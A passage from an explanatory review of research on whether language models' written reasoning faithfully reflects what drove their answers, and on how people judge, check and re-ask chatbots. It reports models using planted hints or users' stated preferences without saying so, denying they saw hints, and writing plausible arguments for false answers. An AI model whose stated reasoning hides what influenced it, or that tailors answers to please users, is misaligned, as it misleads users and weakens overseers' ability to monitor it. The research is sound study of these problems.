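Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong options. The hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between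 40% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 90% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

Across all the cases, the rationale acknowledged the hint 70% of the time, which leaves 3,115 switched answers with no acknowledgement. These figures come from roughly 29,900 questions that Young ran with hints, so about one run in ten ended in a wrong answer that matched the hint and a rationale that did not acknowledge it.

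Models acknowledged 79% of influential hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key and 54% of those that cited a professor. The rate was lowest, at 36%, when the hint said the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. Chatbot users are much more likely to mention an expert's opinion or an earlier answer than a stolen answer key.

Some of the reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate, because the hint didn't affect the answer. Models can vary from run to run even at temperature zero, so a few answers would have switched to the hinted option without the hint. Young asked each model each question only once without a hint, which is not enough to estimate how often this happened.

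A hint that appears in a model's reasoning text may be missing from its final reply, which is often all that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the reasoning and the reply for words connected with that hint.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
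| Reasoning text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The first figure was 20% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and 93% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose final answers never contained any of the words. The true gap may be smaller, because the search counted words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily turn up in thousands of words of reasoning unrelated to the hint. Even so, a final answer that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

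Everyday influences can also be less obvious than a planted note. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county should vote on resettling refugees, along with material that revealed the user's outlook. When the user's message described the outlook directly, 58% of the answers that entered the analysis took the user's side. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when they had to infer the outlook from raw material, such as emails or browsing history. Each question had two sides, so some answers would have matched the user's outlook by chance, with no tailoring to report.

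### The rate depends on who is judging

Different methods of deciding whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint give very different results. Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. The first searched for set phrases. The second did the same, then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

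| Cases counted as faithful | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74% | 83% | 70% |
| Hint cites a professor | 97% | 97% | 54% |
| Hint cites the model's earlier answer | 68% | 69% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all hints | 92% | 95% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all hints | 98% | 99% | 68% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness by the second method but seventh by the third. When the hint cited a professor, the second method counted 883 cases as faithful that Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice.

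The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours B, then gives other reasons for choosing B. A phrase search counts this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the hint, but a stricter judge may not, because the hint isn't presented as a reason. Even a passing mention is useful to a user, since it shows that the professor's opinion may have influenced the answer. The stricter rate is a better guide to whether the written reasoning gives the real reasons for the answer.

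Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, far below all three of Young's figures for that model, but they worded their hints less explicitly and may have tested a different version. The results show that reasoning models often don't mention hints that influenced their answers, but they aren't enough to give a precise rate for reasoning models in general or to rank one model firmly above another.

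### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Planting hints is artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The researchers asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared, such as two films' release dates. Answering "no" to both questions in a pair is a contradiction.

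Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When researchers asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model answered no, giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When they reversed the question, it again answered no, this time giving the reason that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of one another. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. A user who read only the second rationale would find the argument odd, but could not tell from it that the model had applied a different standard to the first question.

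Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one than on the other, leaned towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and made errors that followed that lean. The rates were 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In an earlier version of the study, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions, the rates were between 3.2% and 19.6%.

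These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher ones from the hint test, because the denominators differ. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs of questions, while Young divided only by the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues' test also detects only one kind of influence, a lean towards "yes" or "no".

Reversing a question may also lead the model to recall different facts. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs changed the facts but not the argument, for example by giving two release dates for the same film. But another 18% used the same facts and argued differently, which a difference in recall can't explain. Whatever the cause, the model wrote a plausible argument for a false answer.

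Written reasoning can also misdescribe how a model reached its answer when the answer is right. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for which whole-number powers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. The model tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n above 1. The conclusion is correct, but the model had shown no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model identified the step as invalid. A reader who knows some mathematics could also catch the error, because the proof is visibly incomplete.

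### Cutting and altering the steps

Intervention tests alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues developed several, using a model with 175 billion parameters. In one, they cut off a finished piece of reasoning after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, asking for an answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not change it. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence, as in the television example, and let the model finish.

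The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model was already right on 82% to 96% of those science questions without any reasoning, so it rarely needed the steps.

Reasoning that comes after the decision is called post-hoc, and it can still be faithful. A person who immediately recognizes a whale as a mammal may still give the true grounds when asked. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning that changes the answer can omit other things that changed it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning tend to occur on different questions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already strongly favoured one option, whereas unfaithfulness on its own was more likely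 when their initial preference was weak.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used the cutting method to find where in its reasoning a model settles on an answer. They tested three open-weight reasoning models and kept only the cases in which reasoning had made the model much more confident. Usually a single sentence produced most of the shift toward the final answer. Google's Gemma 4 26B typically reached that point after 13% to 23% of the reasoning text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the questions. The models often wrote phrases of doubt and rechecking after that point, but these barely affected the answer.

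The researchers then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers that came before the answer had settled, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers that came after. When they altered 50%, the model kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

Altering half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the later steps have little or no influence. A real check that finds no mistake would also leave the answer unchanged. Still, a user has no good reason to trust an answer more because the reasoning contains "let me double-check". If the model had already settled on the answer, the recheck may have had little chance of changing it.

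A hint can settle the answer before the reasoning starts. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 accounts of personal disputes in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. The model sided with the writer 37% of the time without a hint and 95% of the time with a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. The hint also reduced the share of responses in which any reasoning step made a lasting difference to the answer, from 58% to 15%.

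### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du and colleagues mainly asked whether the text of a model's reasoning shows which steps influenced the answer. They restarted the model about 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. They counted a step as influential if adding it changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Only the second remark changed the chance of reaching the final answer, although the two look equally important. It raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a sign error.

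Few steps mattered, around 2% of the total in one set of tests. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text. The best model scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped, but mostly with solutions that reached wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% did matter in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers.

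The readers in this experiment were language models, the problems were mathematical and most of the reasoning came from small models, so the figures may not apply to a person reading a chatbot's advice. The experiment also didn't measure logical importance. A line may be essential to a proof but make no measured difference, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. A user can therefore check whether a line is correct and necessary without being able to tell whether it influenced the model.

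### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test sets the wrong standard. Any explanation in words must compress an enormous computation, they say, so it may be incomplete without being false. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to generate a reason for B, which then leads it to answer B. A rationale that gives only that reason omits the professor's opinion but still reports something that influenced the answer.

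They tested this on three small models. The hint test labelled at least 80% of the rationales unfaithful. The researchers then ran two other tests on those rationales, replacing the reasoning with dots and training the model to forget individual steps. In some models, more than half of the rationales affected the answer. This supports their claim that reasoning can omit something and still contribute to the answer.

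Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They generated 128 replies to each question and used them to estimate the chance that at least one reply in a batch of 16 would mention the professor. It was almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. They take the increase with more replies as a sign that many omissions come from limited space, but repeated attempts raise the chance of any occasional event. If each reply had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 replies would give an 89% chance of at least one mention. The user usually reads one reply, and in this example it would omit the professor 87% of the time.

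METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which examines when models need to write things down. Researchers gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models could not solve without written work. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

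METR counted reasoning as faithful if it did either of these things, a looser standard than the hint test's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model that claims to have seen the numbers in a dream, but writes out 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 7 = 23, would pass because a reader can still see where the answer came from, even though the claim about the dream is false.

METR also had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the first model had used one. The second model recognized 99.3% of the cases with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 26. So reasoning that leaves out the clue can still show that the model used it. But the second model had the complete reasoning, which many chatbot users don't see. The problems were also beyond the models' ability, so an answer without a proper solution would stand out.

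The disagreement is narrower than it appears. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that reasoning takes place mainly in a model's internal states and that the text reveals only part of it. But Wang accepts that written steps can be an essential part of the reasoning when a task forces the model to work through them. Long calculations are the most likely to do so. A model can use a hint such as a professor's opinion without writing anything, and METR classed that hint among the trivial ones. A model can presumably use a user's own suggestion in the same way.

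### Reading a rationale for hidden influences

A user who is checking a calculation can largely ignore the question of faithfulness, because a complete and correct solution stands on its own.

Advice is harder to check by reading the reasons given for it. Suppose a user writes that they are leaning towards accepting a job and asks what to do. The chatbot recommends accepting, because the job has higher pay, a shorter commute and better prospects. All three points may be true, but the chatbot may have chosen them because of the user's remark. The user can look for reasons to decline, such as longer hours or less security, but cannot tell from the chatbot's reasons whether their own preference influenced the advice.

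Asking the chatbot what influenced its answer is unreliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it. Gema and colleagues instructed models to explain how each relevant source had shaped the answer. This made at least four of the 15 models more often follow preferences in the user's own message without recording a decision to do so. It is safer for users to leave their preferences out of the question and, if they have already revealed them, to start a new conversation in which the model cannot see earlier remarks.

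Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for confirming correct ones. Finding no fault in the reasoning should reassure a user a great deal about a sum they have fully checked, but much less about a recommendation that matches what they told the chatbot they wanted.

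## How people judge the reasoning they read

A reader can catch a mistake that shows in the text of a rationale, whether or not the rationale is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes explanations that seem clear to people from explanations that help them make better decisions. Many rationales seem clear, but to find out whether they help, researchers have to give people good and bad ones and test whether people can tell them apart.

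### Which mistakes readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in some rationales and asked 800 online workers whether they saw any. Each person judged one case: a picture and a short text about a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the rationale for that verdict. The altered rationales left out an important step, contradicted themselves, or included a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

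| Rationale | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted mistake | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers can't point to an omission on the page as they can to a contradiction or an invented detail. Omissions also seem to be the most common mistake in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for errors in unaltered rationales from six models, it found omissions most often.

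These rates give likelihood ratios for flawed reasoning. If a reader notices no flaw, the odds of a contradiction fall to 0.37 times their earlier value (31.0/84.5), and the odds of an omission fall to 0.72 times theirs (60.6/84.5). The next table applies these ratios to a rationale that has a 30% chance of containing one particular flaw and has no other flaws.

| Possible flaw | Chance of it if the reader reports an error | Chance of it if the reader notices nothing |
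|---|---|---|
| Omission | 52% | 24% |
| Contradiction | 66% | 14% |
| Invented detail | 65% | 15% |

When a reader finds nothing wrong with a rationale, that is moderately good evidence that there is no contradiction, but it hardly changes the chance that something is missing.

These findings all concern the reasoning, not the answer. Park and colleagues paired every scenario with both possible verdicts, so half of the verdicts in each row of the first table were wrong by the benchmark's standard. Finding a flaw in the reasoning therefore gave readers no information about whether the verdict was right. Outside this experiment, bad reasoning and wrong answers often occur together, as they did in LaMDA's word problems, but moral scenarios can't show how closely the two are related.

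Moral scenarios are also limited because people can reasonably disagree about the verdict, and their own views may affect how they read the argument for it. Some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to mention. But participants had only one rationale to read and were asked directly about errors, which probably made them more alert than someone skimming a chatbot's reply.

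Naming the kind of mistake to look for may help, at least when the reader is a model. When Park and colleagues asked a model to find errors in general, it detected 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean rationales. When the prompt described the types of error, the model detected 79% of omissions with the same rate of false alarms. When the prompt asked only about omissions, the model found 90% of them but also flagged half of the clean rationales, so its warnings were much weaker evidence of a real omission. Park and colleagues did not test these prompts on people.

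### Agreement and tone

Participants' trust in the system closely followed their agreement with its verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. People who noticed a planted mistake rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it averaged 3.12, nearly the same as people who read a rationale without one. Among those who read a rationale with an omission, 27.5% missed the problem and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more.

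People who agree with a verdict may read its rationale less carefully, or noticing a mistake may make them agree less. The correlations can't separate these explanations. Participants also answered the question about errors first, which may have influenced their later ratings.

Tone was easier to test because Park and colleagues varied it at random. They added words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some rationales, and "definitely" or "without doubt" to others. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include rationales without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Still, tone had its largest effect on omissions, even though a confident tone doesn't indicate whether a step is missing.

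### When readers cannot solve the problem themselves

People often ask chatbots questions that they understand but can't answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by asking high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

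The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, a justification that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. False trust in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and the ratio is again acceptance of right answers divided by acceptance of wrong ones.

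| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 1.11 | 54% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 1.39 | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 1.29 | 56% | 44% |
| Justification | 74% | 58% | 1.28 | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.44 | 60% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and justifications persuade people without informing them, and increase false trust. Their figures don't support this well. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones, so it seems to have informed them a little.

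Each group made only about 200 judgments, so any of these differences could be due to chance, even the gap of nearly seven points in correct judgments between the best groups and the group that saw only answers. The evidence is clearer that no kind of explanation helped much. If a user is 70% confident in an answer, learning that a reader accepted it should raise that confidence only to 77%, even with the best ratio in the table (1.44).

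Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues infer that the more convincing an explanation is, the worse people become at detecting errors.

This pattern was clear only for the full reasoning. With summaries, accuracy was about the same whether or not people found them helpful. With justifications, people who found them helpful made more accurate judgments than people who didn't (60% against 50%). Cause and effect may also be reversed, because someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to call its explanation helpful.

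The ratings show that people are poor judges of where an explanation comes from. People found 83% of the justifications helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them afterwards. The figure was 57% for the reasoning text that DeepSeek R1 had actually produced.

Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than any explanation. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew straight away how to solve the problem judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve it.

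### Misreading how the steps connect

Readers assume that a sentence in a piece of reasoning depends on the earlier sentences that support it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether this assumption holds for two reasoning models solving grade-school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as one the model had depended on.

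They then gave 80 people 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question highlighted one sentence of the reasoning and asked which of four earlier sentences it depended on. Participants also saw how the highlighted sentence would have begun without the earlier sentence it depended on.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the highlighted sentence gives the length of each sprint. An earlier sentence also gives the length, which makes it the obvious choice, but the correct option was the model's remark that it would break the problem down step by step. The original question also gave the length, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the earlier sentence.

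On average, people chose correctly 29% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer over a question did not help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. People were right 38% of the time when judging DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% of the time when judging Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

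The language models in Du and colleagues' experiment had similar trouble telling which steps influenced an answer, but the two experiments measured different things. Levy and colleagues looked for changes in the next sentence, which may not have affected the final answer.

### Asking for arguments on both sides

One remedy for a one-sided rationale is to ask for the opposing case as well. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. They used claims that people had written to be hard to verify, half of them true and half false. Five groups of 16 people took part, and each person judged 20 claims. To imitate a search engine, the researchers gave some groups ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia.

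The table shows the share of correct judgments, divided by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict.

| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all the claims, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help.

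Arguments for both sides removed most of the harm from wrong explanations, but also much of the benefit from right ones. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right on a fraction p of claims, the expected accuracy of its readers is:

one side: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

both sides: 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

The formulas give the same accuracy with one side as with both when the chatbot is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6). When it is right 90% of the time, they give 82% accuracy with one side and 71% with both. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' justifications and two-sided arguments gives a break-even point of about 64%. Half of the answers in their experiment were wrong, which favoured the two-sided version.

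Both break-even points are rough estimates, and readers may respond differently to the better arguments of current models. Still, asking for both sides of every answer would probably make many users less accurate overall. Asking for both sides makes more sense for questions that chatbots often get wrong, or when accepting a false answer would do far more harm than rejecting a true one.

The two cases are more useful when readers can learn more from them than which one is more persuasive. Participants mostly compared how strong the two sides sounded, and ChatGPT could invent facts for the wrong side. In about a quarter of their comments, though, participants said that both sides supported the same verdict. For example, one false claim gave a price for the only original sled prop from *Citizen Kane*, but even the supporting argument included the fact that there was more than one sled.

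Contradictions also helped people who saw only one side. In 41% of the comments about how they had overruled a wrong explanation, people mentioned that it contradicted itself. People who also had the Wikipedia passages relied mainly on those.

### Explaining why the model is unsure

Users can't tell from a confidence percentage what the doubt is about. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a method for explaining the doubt in words, such as by pointing to conflicting evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on 208 people.

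Each participant saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two pieces of evidence they could open. One group also read explanations of the model's uncertainty, another read ordinary justifications of its verdict, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

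| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could be due to chance. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but there was no evidence that either improved their decisions. Both led people to open less of the evidence.

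Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory, and one example suggests why. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model rejected it with 31% certainty. The explanation said that the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" in one source supported the claim, but they came from a headline saying that a professor had *not* said this. The explanation may have been accurate about what lowered the model's certainty, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the evidence really conflicted.

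The evidence itself was more useful. Participants said they had used it in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and only three people never opened any. They checked far more than people did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where most ignored the links. Checking was easier here because the text opened in the same window, and people had a stronger reason to check because their task was to assess the AI's verdict.

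### Changing how the reasoning looks

Reasoning models can write thousands of words for a simple problem, and few users will read them all. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that uses another model to divide the reasoning into phases, such as a first attempt and later rechecking, and summarize each one. Users can view the phases as blocks or on a timeline, then click through to the original text.

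Eighteen people tried both layouts and the plain text on three easy problems. They found the layouts less tiring and described the model's approach somewhat better with them. All but one preferred a layout. But the layouts didn't make them better at judging whether the answer was right. Seventeen judged correctly with the plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to leave much room for improvement, so this isn't evidence that layouts can't help.

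Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, planted mistakes in solutions to school maths problems. They randomly assigned 125 students to read the solutions as plain text or in one of three interactive versions. Students given plain text correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 73.5% of the time. Those given an interactive version with a diagram linking each quantity to the calculation it came from were correct 85.6% of the time.

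However, nine of every ten solutions contained a mistake, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%. The test also could not reliably show whether the diagrams led students to mark more correct solutions as wrong. There is better evidence that the diagrams helped students find the faulty step, which they identified 85% of the time with the diagrams and 66% with plain text. Calling every solution wrong would not have told them where the mistake was.

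In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had fifty people compare six reasoning formats written by GPT-5. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning in plain text gave the best results: people located 95.5% of the planted mistakes and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the mistakes and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of the correct solutions. Slightly more people chose the planned format as their favourite, by 26% to 22%.

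Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the percentages are imprecise. The formats also differed in wording and detail, while Zhou and colleagues presented the same steps in different ways. The results are therefore compatible, because a diagram may help people follow a calculation while extra headings and plans may just give them more to read. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, so their high detection rates don't apply to missing steps.

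Other tools mark suspicious steps for the reader. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes one that highlights likely errors in red. It is designed to flag too many steps rather than too few, because dismissing a false alarm takes less work than searching a long text for a missed error. This is reasonable as long as the user also checks the unmarked steps when the answer matters. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognize right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

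## Asking the same question several times

A reader who can't judge the reasoning behind an answer can still ask the question several times and compare the answers. This self-consistency check takes a few more minutes and requires no outside source or knowledge of the subject. If a question has one right answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one is wrong. If all the answers match, the user learns less, because a model can repeat a mistake.

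### How to run the check

1. Phrase the question so that it has one short answer, and don't hint at what the answer might be.
2. Ask it in a fresh session, a new conversation in which the model cannot see its earlier answer.
3. Ask again in several more fresh sessions, changing the wording but not the meaning. If the question has options, put them in a different order each time.
4. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
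5. Divide the number of answers in the largest group by the total number of answers. The result is the agreement share.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked what the drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If a user asked five times and got KRAS G12C three times and KRAS G12D twice, the agreement share would be 3/5, or 0.6.

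The session needs to be fresh because chatbot software gives the model the whole conversation each time it writes a reply. An earlier answer becomes part of the text the model continues, so a second answer may match only because the model copied the first. Some chatbots also carry details over from past conversations, and the user should switch that feature off for the check. If the chatbot searches the web, it may find the same page every time, and the matching answers then count as one source.

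The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can strongly affect a model's answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each of 48 hard science questions, with the options in three different orders. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. If someone had repeated these questions with the options in one fixed order, some of the agreement between answers would have come from the options' positions.

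Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of answer options, at least on questions they usually answer correctly. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. For the six strongest, shuffling the options changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points over 1,037 questions. Shuffling is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

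If a question doesn't come with answer options, it is better not to add any, because options make it easier for answers to agree by luck. Two random guesses among four options match a quarter of the time, but two random guesses at a birthday almost never match.

Grouping the answers takes some judgment. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. For a question about when a television service launched, Farquhar and colleagues' software treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers, so it wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A person grouping the answers can decide whether the exact day matters.

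Repeating a question more times makes it less likely that all the answers will agree by chance. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Three answers will all match 25% of the time, and five will all match 6% of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five answers will all repeat that error 59% of the time, and no practical number of repeats will reliably reveal it.

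A user can also stop early when the first few answers agree. Ding simulated such a rule on stored answers. The rule used about 20 answers per question on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Why the most common answer can beat a single one

Repeated answers can also give the user a better answer, if the user takes the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model has a 60% chance of giving the right one each time, independently of its other attempts. In five attempts it gives three right answers 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% of the time and five 7.8% of the time. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time. In general, for a chance p of being right:

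chance that a majority of five is right = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting favors the answer the model is more likely to give, whether or not it is true.

Here p is the model's chance of answering one particular question correctly, which can differ greatly from its average score. Suppose a model averages 60% on a test of two-option questions. If it has a 60% chance on every question, taking the majority of five answers raises its score to 68%. If it always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the other 40% wrong, voting changes nothing.

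When a question has many possible answers, whether voting helps depends on how often the model is wrong and how much its wrong answers differ. For example, a model might have a 40% chance of giving the right answer on each of five attempts. If its wrong answers are all different, the right one wins with at least two votes, which happens 66% of the time. If its wrong answers are all the same, the right one needs at least three votes, which happens 32% of the time.

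Voting makes a right answer less likely on some hard questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a study by Utkarsh Bahuguna in which this happened on 57% of hard science questions for one small model and 66% for another.

A plain count of the votes seems to be enough. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that showed signs of higher confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and question set. None improved on plain voting by more than chance would explain. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

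### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Two biographies of the same person will differ even if both are accurate, so the user needs to compare individual claims. Researchers have developed two ways of doing this.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced the more direct method in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 short Wikipedia-style articles, then up to 20 more versions of each. They checked each sentence in the original article against each new version by asking another model, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A sentence's score was the share of versions that did not support it. A high score meant that the sentence was probably false.

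Articles' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of their accuracy. With four new versions instead of 20, the correlation was 0.76, so a user loses little by stopping at four. The test was favourable because 73% of GPT-3's sentences contained an error and many articles were entirely false. Current models make fewer mistakes of that kind.

Manakul and colleagues also compared each article with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and the correlation rose to 0.86. That paragraph was more useful than 20 more attempts by the model, so it is better to consult a good source first when one is easy to find.

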